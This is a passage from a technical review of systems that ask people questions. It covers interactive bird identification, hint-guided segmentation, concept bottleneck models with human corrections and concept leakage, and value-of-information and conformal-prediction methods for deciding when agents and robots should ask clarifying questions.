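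A separate simulation, without computer vision, tested the model of human error. Branson and colleagues first assumed that users always answer exactly as a field guide would. Accuracy then reached 100% within eight questions, about the minimum for telling 200 species apart with yes-or-no answers. When they kept that assumption but used people's real answers, accuracy stalled at around 20%. People disagree about whether a bird is brown or buff, and one answer that contradicts the field guide permanently eliminates the correct species. With the learned error rates, accuracy kept rising as the questions continued, though it took many more questions than with ideal users. However good its vision software is, an interface that treats people's answers as certain can fail even when most of them are right.

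### People who could not tell which answer was right

The times in the table don't include the time users would spend checking a suggested species. The simulations also assumed that users never accept a wrong species or miss the right one. Branson and colleagues tested this assumption with 27 people, who each used a web version of the system to identify ten birds. The page showed the ten most likely species. Users could click on a species to see more photographs of it, compare them with the bird they were identifying, and then accept the species or return to the questions.

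Twenty of the participants were students who knew nothing about birds and had not used the system before. They took 73.7 seconds per bird and chose the right species 54% of the time. Three expert birders using the same system took 31.9 seconds per bird and got 93% right. Many species of sparrow look alike to a novice, who may accept a wrong one without realising that there are others to consider.

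The participants also had a reason to stop early, because Branson and colleagues had told them to minimise a score in which 45 seconds counted as much as choosing the wrong species from the right genus. Students who had practised on three photographs took 52.7 seconds per bird, while those who had practised on one took 99.6 seconds, with similar accuracy. The vision software was only about 30% accurate during the study. The students might have done better with the final version, but that version was right about 55% of the time by itself, as often as the students were with the earlier version's help.

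The system helped people more than whatbird.com, an online field guide that asks about features and treats the answers as exact. Five participants also identified birds with whatbird.com. They took 219 seconds per bird, and their choices were on average about twice as far from the right species in the biological classification as choices made with the system. The sample is small, but the difference is large and fits the simulation in which exact matching failed.

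The user of such a system has to describe the bird and decide when the system has found the right species. Novices can describe birds tolerably well, and the learned error rates make up for many of their mistakes. Recognizing the right species takes some of the expertise that the user came to the system for, and the model doesn't allow for mistakes in that decision. Average times from simulations that assume perfect checking are therefore best used to compare versions of the software, not to estimate how long a real person would need.

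### Changing a fixed network with a hint

In the bird system, the user's answers change the vision software's output probabilities but don't affect its classifier. A click only specifies which part of the image the software should examine. *Guide Me* (Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that uses a hint to change a trained neural network's internal processing of a single image, without retraining.

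Their task was semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns every pixel to a class such as "dog", "sofa" or "background". The standard score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labelling assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. It then averages the results over the classes. If a dog covers 100 pixels, and the network marks 80 of them as "dog" along with 20 pixels of sofa, the score for "dog" is 80/120, or 67%.

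Rupprecht and colleagues split the network at a middle layer. The first part turns the image into channels, which are coarse grids of the kind that Grad-CAM uses. The second part turns the channels into labels for the pixels. Between the two parts, the researchers insert a step that rescales the values. If A is the value in row i and column j of channel k, the new value is

A′ = (1 + α_i + β_j + γ_k) · A + δ_k

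α and β strengthen or weaken particular rows and columns, which controls where in the image the change applies. γ strengthens or weakens whole channels, which controls which patterns count. If α and β are zero, a γ of −1 switches a channel off and a γ of 1 doubles it. δ shifts the whole channel up or down. All of them start at zero, which leaves the network unchanged.

Suppose the user says that a pixel belongs to a dog. The software adjusts α, β, γ and δ in small steps, by the same method used in training, until the network's prediction for that pixel moves towards "dog". The adjustments apply only to this image. Because a channel covers the whole image, strengthening the patterns that make one pixel look like part of a dog also changes the labels of other pixels with the same patterns, so one label can correct a whole region. The network could also satisfy the hint by labelling the entire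 image "dog", but the software reduces this risk by starting from zero and looking for a small change that is sufficient.

The system asks about the pixel where the probabilities of the two most likely classes are closest. A pixel with 0.46 for "dog" and 0.44 for "sofa" is chosen before one with 0.70 and 0.20. This takes much less computation than expected information gain, but it measures only how uncertain the network is about that pixel, not how much the answer would improve the rest of the image. The most uncertain pixel may be on the edge of an object whose interior the network has already labelled correctly.

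On PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the network scored 62.6 without help, 76.9 after ten questions about each image and 81.0 after twenty, so the first ten questions added much more than the next ten. All the answers came from the dataset's correct labels, so the experiment did not measure the effect of human error. A person who clicks slightly outside the dog, or calls an armchair a sofa, would give the network a false label. Unlike the method of Branson and colleagues, this one does not learn how often people make such errors.

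Rupprecht and colleagues also trained a second network to turn sentences such as "find the person" into values for the same adjustments. On a harder dataset with 182 classes, the segmentation network scored 30.5 on its own and 36.5 with one hint in their best version. Software wrote the hints by comparing the network's output with the correct labels, so each one pointed to a real mistake. The hints are corrections rather than replies to a query, since the network doesn't choose what to ask. Hints naming a class the network had missed helped more than hints to remove a wrong class, because the latter don't identify the correct replacement. In a test with several hints per image, the score rose from 30.5 to 35.0 after two hints and then fell to 31.4 after four, because the repeated adjustments exaggerated some channels.

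### Automatic systems now

Both systems made up for weaknesses in vision software, which is now accurate on these tests. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists 93.1% as the best result on CUB-200-2011 for a model designed to tell similar categories apart, and *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reports 92.7% for another. The three expert birders scored 93%, though on only thirty photographs. With software this accurate, a simulated user in the 2014 experiment would stop before the first question for more than nine birds out of ten. A novice free to overrule the software might well make the results worse.

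Automatic segmentation had already overtaken the guided network when *Guide Me* appeared. The best system on PASCAL VOC then scored 86.9 without asking any questions, and Rupprecht and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately chosen a somewhat outdated network because asking a person was not worthwhile with the best ones. More recent systems reach similar scores even when trained on different collections of images. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) lists one that scores 82.5 on PASCAL VOC. *dinov3.seg* (2026) reports a score of 97.86, but on a 20-class version of the test that is not directly comparable.

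*Retrieve and Segment* also suggests a more efficient use of people's time. A combination of general-purpose models scored 31.3 on PASCAL VOC without examples, 73.2 with a small set of labelled images, and 82.1 with a larger set. Those labels help with every later image, whereas the twenty answers about one photograph in *Guide Me* don't help with the next.

General-purpose models are still much weaker than specialised ones at telling similar birds apart. Yu and colleagues tested InternVL3, a fairly small model that handles both images and text. It could tell a bird from an insect more than 99% of the time, but it picked the right species from others of the same genus only 61% of the time. It identified the pattern on a bird's breast in 65% of cases and the colour of the wings in 30%. Some of those errors may only be disagreements with the person who labelled the photograph, because the correct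 answers come from the Mechanical Turk labels, and according to Wah and colleagues only one worker described each photograph. Even so, a person who can report the colour of a wing could help a model like this one. For common birds, though, switching to a specialised classifier would help more and wouldn't take up anyone's time.

High scores on the bird test also mean less than they seem to. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) points out that most such datasets use a closed list of categories and give labels without evidence for them. A classifier trained on 200 species will assign one of those names to any bird it is shown, including one whose species is not on the list.

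The best remaining reason to ask a person is that they may know something the image doesn't show, like the birdwatcher who saw the sparrow hop clear of the leaves. Branson and colleagues attributed the experts' errors partly to missing evidence, since birders also rely on song, behaviour, location and views from other angles. They suggested adding questions about behaviour and habitat, which better vision software would not make redundant. Every answer in the simulations and in *Guide Me* described something in the image itself, so these experiments did not test this kind of help. They measured only the kind that better vision software is most likely to replace.

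An image also can't show what the user wants. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) deals with searches in which the user supplies a picture and describes a change to it. If the picture contains a dog and a cat, the system may need to ask which of them should change. Like the bird system, it picks the question with the highest expected information gain, but the possible answers are candidate images instead of species. It predicts replies by having a language model work out what a user looking for each candidate image would say, whereas Branson and colleagues counted what real people said. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) applies the same general idea to ambiguous questions about a picture, and has people judge whether the model's clarifying questions are clear and relevant to the image.

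Wrong replies may mislead these newer models more than they misled the bird system. When Yu and colleagues added misleading text to yes-or-no questions about a bird's species, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, another general-purpose model, fell from 71% to 29%. Guessing would give 50%, so the text often overrode what was visible in the photograph. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell less, from 74% to 63%. The bird system could recover from a false answer because it had a measured error rate for every question. A model that reads the user's reply only as more text has no such rate to use in weighting the reply.

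## Models that ask a person to label concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from the values of named concepts, and a person can replace one of these values with their own answer. Researchers had built such models for particular tasks for years before *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described a simple way to turn an ordinary image network into one. The method resizes one layer to hold one value per concept and trains that layer to match concept labels that people have already supplied.

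### Two steps and three ways to train them

The model has the form

y = f(g(x))

The concept predictor g turns the photograph x into a list of concept values, and the label predictor f turns that list into the output y. Here f stands for the second half of the model only, not for the whole of it. Training needs photographs with both the true concepts c and the true label y, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

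- **Independent training** fits g to predict c from x and, separately, fits f to predict y from the true c. Until inference, f never receives one of g's mistakes.
- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, but then fits f on g's predictions, so f can adjust to the mistakes that g tends to make.
- **Joint training** fits both together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j). L_Y is the error in the label, L_C is the error in each concept j, and λ sets how much the concept errors count.

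If λ is close to zero, nothing holds the concept values to their names, and joint training produces an ordinary network.

### Correcting one concept

Suppose the photograph shows the song sparrow with leaves across its breast, and g gives 0.2 for "striped chest", 0.4 for "rusty cap" and 0.1 for "pink bill". For each species, a linear label predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. It then turns the totals into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the bird system. The weights below are invented.

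| | Value from g | Song sparrow | Chipping sparrow | Field sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of striped chest | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight of rusty cap | 0.4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of pink bill | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability | | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Total with striped chest set to 1 | | 2.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Probability with striped chest set to 1 | | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

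The model's first answer is "chipping sparrow". When the user changes "striped chest" from 0.2 to 1, the total for song sparrow rises by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, the other two totals each fall by 0.8, and the answer becomes "song sparrow". The user can also make such changes just to see what happens, which produces counterfactual explanations.

An ordinary network is hard to control in the same way. Koh and colleagues trained simple detectors to read the bird concepts from the internal values of an already trained network. The detectors got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate detector would not have shown how to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

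### What correct answers can achieve

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on two tasks. One was grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was identifying the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011, using 112 concepts. Without interventions, the bottleneck models graded knees about as well as an ordinary network. On birds, the jointly trained bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of images and the other two bottleneck models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

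To simulate a person, the software replaced g's value for a concept with the true value from the dataset. On the knee data, replacing just two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections and best with all ten concepts corrected, as one would expect, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values. On the bird data, it took several corrections to produce a large gain, partly because the software chose them at random and many must have been irrelevant.

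However, when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model for the knee task with λ at only 0.01, giving it correct concept values made its grades slightly worse. On both tasks, the models that were most accurate without corrections were not the ones that corrections improved most. A developer who chooses a model by its unaided accuracy may therefore choose one that improves little when users correct it.

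The bird results also depend on a simulated user who is unusually well informed. Individual descriptions of the photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were described as having black wings, every crow was labeled that way. Because all birds of a species share the same labels, the simulated user answers like someone who has already identified the bird and is reading from a field guide. Koh and colleagues corrected only concepts that were visible in the photograph, but they still call the results optimistic.

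### Letting the model choose the question

In Koh and colleagues' experiments the order of the corrections was either fixed or random. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the order depend on the photograph. Their method gives each concept i a score:

score_i = α · uncertainty_i + β · influence_i − γ · cost_i

The uncertainty is the entropy of g's prediction for the concept. The influence is how far the probability of the currently leading label would move, on average, if the model learned the answer. The designer sets the cost, and the software rescales each term to run from 0 to 1 and picks the weights α, β and γ that work best on a separate set of labelled examples. It then proceeds greedily:

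1. The model computes its concepts and its output.
2. The software scores every concept that it has not yet asked about.
3. It asks for the concept with the highest score, puts the answer in place of g's value and recomputes the output.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the next question would exceed the budget.

In the sparrow example, the rusty cap is the most uncertain concept, with an entropy of 0.97 bits against 0.72 for the chest and 0.47 for the bill. The chest has the most influence, but the measure gives that influence a very small value. If the answer is "striped", the probability of chipping sparrow falls from 0.39 to 0.05, and if it is "plain", it rises to 0.45. Weighted by g's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, these average 0.37, less than 0.02 from the present value. The formula takes the average before the absolute value, so rises and falls largely cancel, even when one of the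 answers would change the predicted species. The bird system's information gain instead measures the remaining uncertainty separately for each answer. Still, Chauhan and colleagues found on the bird data that uncertainty or influence alone beat a fixed order of questions, and that combining them worked better than using either one.

They tested the method on the same bird and knee datasets and on chest X-rays, which the model had to classify as normal or abnormal using 13 concepts. They report a gain of 5–10% over competitive alternatives after five questions. Elsewhere they report 20–25% over any fixed order of questions, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. A method based on reinforcement learning did slightly better on the knee dataset after the first few questions. A procedure that could see the correct label when choosing its questions did much better on all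 three datasets, which suggests that the rule for choosing questions could be improved.

Costs matter most for the chest X-rays, because a lay person can see a pacemaker or a fracture but other findings require a radiologist. After consulting specialists, Chauhan and colleagues assigned costs of 1, 3 and 10 according to difficulty. The version that used these costs performed better than the version that ignored them, for the same total cost.

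Chauhan and colleagues state that they ran no experiments with people. The answers to these questions came from the datasets' stored labels. In one example, the fixed order asked about the shape of a bird's bill and the colour of its wings, which the photograph shows fairly well. The new method asked about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. Someone with only the photograph couldn't answer those questions, but the simulated person could, because the stored labels describe the species. A rule that favours concepts the software can't make out will tend to pick ones that people find hard too.

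### Unsure and mistaken people

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which people could say how sure they were of their answers. The researchers recruited 89 people online, and each described two bird photographs using all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and bill shape. For each group, participants ticked the plausible options and dragged a bar to give each one a probability, producing 4,984 answers in total. About half of the photographs were ones that concept models usually got wrong.

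The participants tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, and 0 and 100 were their most common answers. Most were reasonably well calibrated overall, but a few were far off, and the many correct zeros for rare options such as purple improved the calibration scores. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against species averages, so some of the apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

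A model can use an uncertain answer directly. If the user is 70% sure that the chest is striped, the value becomes 0.7 instead of 1, and the song sparrow in the example above gets a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.90. But in simulations with other images, models trained only on labels treated as fully certain gained much less from corrections once the answers contained even a little uncertainty. With the real answers about birds, some corrections changed the predicted species from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, even though the software used the correct species to choose the questions. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the lost benefit, but in the simulations too much uncertainty in training made the results worse.

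The wording of the answer options also matters. When an interface records confidence in words, the developer has to guess how confident the person was. The people who first described these birds could mark an answer only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When Collins and colleagues tried different numbers for "probably", the model's accuracy sometimes changed dramatically.

Mistakes can do more harm than doubt, because an ordinary intervention completely overwrites g's value. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured this with pictures of fictional robots, which a known rule sorted into two types. They compared perfect answers with those of a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and those of a language model that was given the same image and was right about 80% of the time. The table gives the share of robots that a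 standard concept bottleneck model classified correctly.

| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect answers | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

Extra questions do no harm when every answer is correct. With the fallible expert, the first answer helped most and later ones undid some of the gain, presumably because they replaced values that g already had right. The language model was no less accurate than the expert on average, but its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, where it did no better than chance. The detector for knees was also at chance, so this was the concept that most needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the gains from the two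 sets of answers were also swapped. How much the answers help therefore depends on the answerer's accuracy on the concepts that the software can't detect, much more than on average accuracy.

### Learning when to defer

The bird system of Branson and colleagues gave an answer less weight if people often got that question wrong. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, take a different approach and train the model to judge when a person's answer is worth having. Each concept predictor gets one extra possible output, "defer", and so does the label predictor. When it defers, the person's answer goes into the model. The training aims to minimise a total penalty, which for each concept and label is:

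- 0 if the model answers correctly and 1 if it answers wrongly;
- d if the model defers and the person is right, and d + 1 if the person is wrong.

Here d is the penalty for asking. If d is 0.1 and the person gets this kind of question wrong 20% of the time, deferring carries an average penalty of 0.3, so the model should ask only when its own chance of error is above 30%. If the person never errs, that threshold falls to 10%. Software cannot minimise the overall penalty directly, so Pugnana and colleagues derived a smoother substitute and proved that minimising it also minimises the original, provided that the parts of the model are trained separately. The method has to learn where the person goes wrong, so it needs a record of their answers to the training examples.

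On the bird data, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible answers about concepts from the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded, and assumed that the person always knew the species. When the penalty for asking was low, the model left the identification to the person. At higher penalties, a version that could also ask about concepts was no more accurate than one that could ask only about the species. The researchers conclude that there is no advantage in deferring concepts to people who may get them wrong. This is partly a success, since a good rule should avoid asking people when they can't help. But on this dataset, the method did not make fallible concept labels useful.

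Individual cases can look better than the average. For a sparrow half hidden by grass, the model asked about five of the 112 concepts, including the hard-to-see underparts, bill and back. Some of the answers were wrong, but together they corrected the model's prediction of the species.

Deferring the label to a person worked better when the concepts left out information needed to classify an image. In a set of everyday photographs, the concepts were not enough to distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking questions, the system labelled 98.4% of the images correctly and referred about 18% of them to people, whose labels were real rather than simulated. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, accuracy fell to 82.9%.

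In another test of whether asking is worth the effort, Skirzyński and colleagues had models check completed Sudoku boards and pass doubtful ones to a person. The model had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided. It could decide 79.8% of boards alone and 88.5% after the person had checked all 27 concepts (one for each row, column and block) on every doubtful board. After subtracting the share of concepts that the person had to check, the net saving was 79.8% with no questions, 81.9% with up to three per doubtful board and 74.5% with all 27. The results varied a lot between runs, but the last few questions may add more work than they save, which a developer who counted only the boards decided would miss.

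### Why a correct answer can do harm

Song sparrows and Lincoln's sparrows both have striped chests, though the stripes on a Lincoln's sparrow are finer. Suppose that g gives "striped chest" a value of about 0.9 for a song sparrow and about 0.6 for a Lincoln's sparrow. A label predictor trained on these values can learn to separate the two species at a cut-off of 0.75, for example by applying the logistic function to 10 × (value − 0.75) to get the probability of song sparrow. For a Lincoln's sparrow with a value of 0.6, this probability is 18%, so the model predicts the species correctly. If a user then confirms that the chest is striped, the value becomes 1 and the probability of song sparrow rises to 92%. The model now predicts the wrong species, even though the user labeled the chest correctly.

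Researchers call this concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it by comparing the model's value for a concept, Ĉ_i, with the true value, C_i. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i ; Y) > I(C_i ; Y)

where I is mutual information, the expected information gain about one quantity from learning another, and Y is the label. The true value "striped" says nothing about which of the two sparrows the bird is, whereas the model's 0.6 says a great deal. In inter-concept leakage, the value for one concept carries extra information about another, as when the number for "striped chest" also reveals the colour of the bill. The concept predictor can look perfectly accurate throughout, since both 0.6 and 0.9 count as "striped".

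Joint training encourages leakage because g can reduce the label error by encoding extra information about the label in the concept values. Sequential training also allows leakage, since f learns from g's exact outputs. Pugnana and colleagues chose independent training partly because it trains f on true concept values of 0 and 1, so f can't learn to use this extra information.

Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting concepts can sharply reduce accuracy in models whose concept labels came from software instead of people. One standard model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly before any correction, but only 53.6%, little better than chance, after they replaced every concept with its true value. To find the cause, they replaced the model's concept values with the same values rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding 0.6 up to 1 doesn't change the model's answer about whether a robot has a concept,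 but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have been relying on the exact numbers. They saw the same drop in accuracy on two real datasets. The finding matters because many developers now automate concept labelling, which is expensive to do by hand.

### Attempts to remove leakage

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) add a training penalty that discourages concept values from carrying more information about the photograph than the label requires. On the bird photographs, the penalty raised a jointly trained model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. A score for impurity within single concepts fell from 4.69 to 2.01, but a score for impurity spread across the whole set of concepts fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. In simulated interventions, the unpenalised joint model's accuracy dipped partway through a series of corrections, while the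 penalised models' accuracy rose steadily.

The results support the method better than they support the theory behind it. In some cases, the penalised models' concepts retained more information about the photograph than the plain models' concepts did, although the penalty should reduce that information. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the plain models had discarded useful information as well as noise. Accuracy remained well below the 91.9% of their comparison network without concepts.

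Independent training does not guarantee that a concept matches its name. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Galliamov and colleagues, 2021) found that joint and sequential training encoded more extra information than independent training, but that concepts often failed to correspond to the relevant parts of the image under all three methods. Good accuracy does not guarantee a match either. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model has enough concepts, a linear label predictor can remain accurate even if the concept layer's weights are random, because it can learn to undo their effect.

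Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the list of numbers with text. One model writes several captions for the photograph, software deletes the names of species and groups, and a second model classifies the captions without access to the image. They call this free of leakage by construction. The classifier can't influence how the captions are written, but the choice of words could still carry hints that a reader would miss. In their test of "human intervention", software rather than a person inserted a phrase typical of the correct species into each caption, which raised accuracy on the 20 hardest bird species from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the text affects the output, but the software needed the correct label to choose the phrase.

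### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. If nobody thought to label scales, a model limited to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. The missing information still has to reach the model's prediction, and the practical aim should be to let it through without spoiling the user's corrections.

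The proposal is to divide the model's representation of each concept into a part that an intervention changes and a remainder that it leaves alone. In the Lincoln's sparrow example, "striped" would go into the first part and the fineness of the stripes into the second, so confirming the stripes would no longer erase the difference between the species. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training:

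L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

This is the error in the label after every concept has been set to its true value. Training penalizes a model that becomes less accurate after receiving correct answers.

The test used the bird data with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage got 47.6% of the species right. A model with 500 additional unnamed values, trained with the new term, got 73.3% right and improved further with corrections. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 of them were the same. Without the new term, the average was 2.0. This result contradicts the argument that leakage necessarily ruins interventions, at least when the answers are true labels.

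The argument about explanation is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, so the user may as well have the more accurate, leaky model. But the model without leakage computes the species from only the 22 values, so a user can see exactly how it reached its answer, even though that answer is often wrong. Much of the leaky model's accuracy comes from 500 values that the user can't read or correct, like the unnamed remainder in Steerling-8B. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make interventions less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of data and that models may learn misleading shortcuts, but treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

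Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether extra information can make up for a missing concept, although not with this training term. Their robots had ten types of foot, but the training data covered only six. After perfect corrections, a standard concept model classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, because none of its concepts described the new shapes. Three other designs passed information from the image around or alongside the named concepts. Even with every concept corrected, none of them beat an ordinary network without concepts, which classified 88% of the robots correctly. In one of the three, the internal values encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use. A person looking at the picture could have described the feet at once, but the model had no concept for recording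 that description.

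## Language models and robots that ask before they act

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which can ask only about the concepts on its list, a language model can ask about anything it can put into words, but its questions aren't written in advance. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The software has to detect that the instruction is incomplete, phrase a question about the bowls, and decide whether the answer is worth interrupting the user.

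Better vision software would not help here, because a camera cannot show which bowl the user meant. The output is now an action, so a mistake may be hard to undo. This matters especially for agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running commands.

### When an answer is worth an interruption

Decision theory has a rule for this: ask only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a to a user who wants θ. The value of acting at once is

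V(b) = max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

An answer y to question q changes the probabilities to b_y, so the value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent subtracts the penalty c for asking from each question's value of information, VoI(q). If the highest result is above zero, the agent asks that question. Otherwise, it acts.

Suppose a user asks for a flight to London without giving a time. From past trips, the agent estimates a 0.7 probability that the user wants a morning flight and a 0.3 probability that they want an evening one. The right flight is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one is worth 0. Booking the morning flight now has an expected value of 7, and asking first raises it to 10 if the user answers correctly. The question is therefore worth 3, and the agent should ask if the inconvenience to the user is less than 3. If the right flight were worth only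 1, the question would be worth 0.3, and an inconvenience of 0.5 would not be justified.

The agent's uncertainty is 0.88 bits in both cases, so a rule based on information gain or a fixed confidence threshold would treat them alike.

The value of a question also falls quickly when answers are unreliable. If the user hasn't checked their calendar and answers correctly only 80% of the time, the question is worth 1 instead of 3. At 70% accuracy it is worth nothing, because after the answer "evening" the two flights are equally likely and the agent can do no better than book the morning one. The question still has positive information gain, because the answer reduces the uncertainty by about 0.1 bits on average.

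*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the agent afterwards. If changing the flight is free, it is better to book the morning flight without asking, because the user has to correct the agent only 30% of the time, while a question always takes up the user's time. If the ticket is non-refundable, it is better to ask first.

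In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, a language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, scores them, and simulates the user's reply to each possible question, so the estimates are only as good as those guesses. They tested the system with users simulated by another language model. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that used information gain gave answers almost as good but asked more questions. In a simulated household, where the agent had to cook according to a user's unstated preferences, the system satisfied 56–59% of them. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. People who checked 89 of the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer agreed with 72 of them.

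### Keeping every action that might be right

The method of Ren and colleagues doesn't weigh costs. The developer chooses a success rate, and the robot asks as often as it needs to in order to reach it. The method relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of candidates that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

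1. The developer chooses a tolerated failure rate ε, say 0.15, and collects N situations of the kind the robot will face. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. In each situation, a language model lists four possible actions and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model scores them as it would the answers to a multiple-choice question, and someone labels the correct one.
3. The software subtracts the correct action's score from 1, so a high result means that the model thought the correct action unlikely. It sorts the N results from low to high and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, here the 341st. This value is q̂.
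4. In a new situation, the software keeps every action that scores at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

The developer does steps 1 to 3, the calibration, only once. If a new situation comes from the same source as the 400, its result in step 3 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are not accurate probabilities. Ren and colleagues also make the cut-off slightly more cautious, so that the success rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets a developer might collect.

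Suppose q̂ is 0.7, which makes the cut-off 0.3, and ignore the fifth option for simplicity.

| Action | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.07 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | No |

Two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the first two scores had been 0.75 and 0.15, the robot would have acted without asking. A developer who tolerates fewer failures gets a lower cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.05, the robot would also have offered to put the plastic bowl in the sink.

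The method guarantees that, over many situations like those in the calibration set, the kept actions will include the correct one at least 85% of the time. Because this is an average, it doesn't guarantee the result for this particular instruction, and the rate could be 95% for clear instructions and 60% for vague ones. The guarantee may also fail in a different kitchen, or with a person who chooses the wrong option. The method can also meet its target by asking the person for help almost every time.

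In a test in an office kitchen, a real robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help 67% of the time. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry out a correct plan. Without help, it chose a correct plan 62% of the time. A simpler method, which added options until their scores reached a fixed total, needed help 81% of the time to achieve the same share of correct plans. When Ren and colleagues tried a weaker language model, without the robot, their method still met the target but required help in 86% of cases.

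Another robot sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preference for healthy items. With help, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without it, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues assumed in all the experiments that the person helps faithfully, so the tests did not measure the effects of human error.

The two approaches could also lead to different decisions about the bowls. Conformal prediction counts a ruined microwave and a misplaced doughnut as one failure each. The value-of-information rule can weigh them differently, but it does not guarantee a success rate, and someone has to assign a numerical value to each outcome.

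### Whether agents notice the gap

Most studies of whether models ask clarifying questions use software tasks, because automatic tests can check whether the finished program works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 real bug reports, leaving out details that a programmer would need. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and had the full report. None of the six models tested asked questions unless instructed to. Requiring them to ask raised the success rate by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the performance it had when given the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

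Deciding when to ask was harder. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reliably told incomplete reports from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Some models also made poor use of the answers they received. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, then searched the code for those files even after being told.

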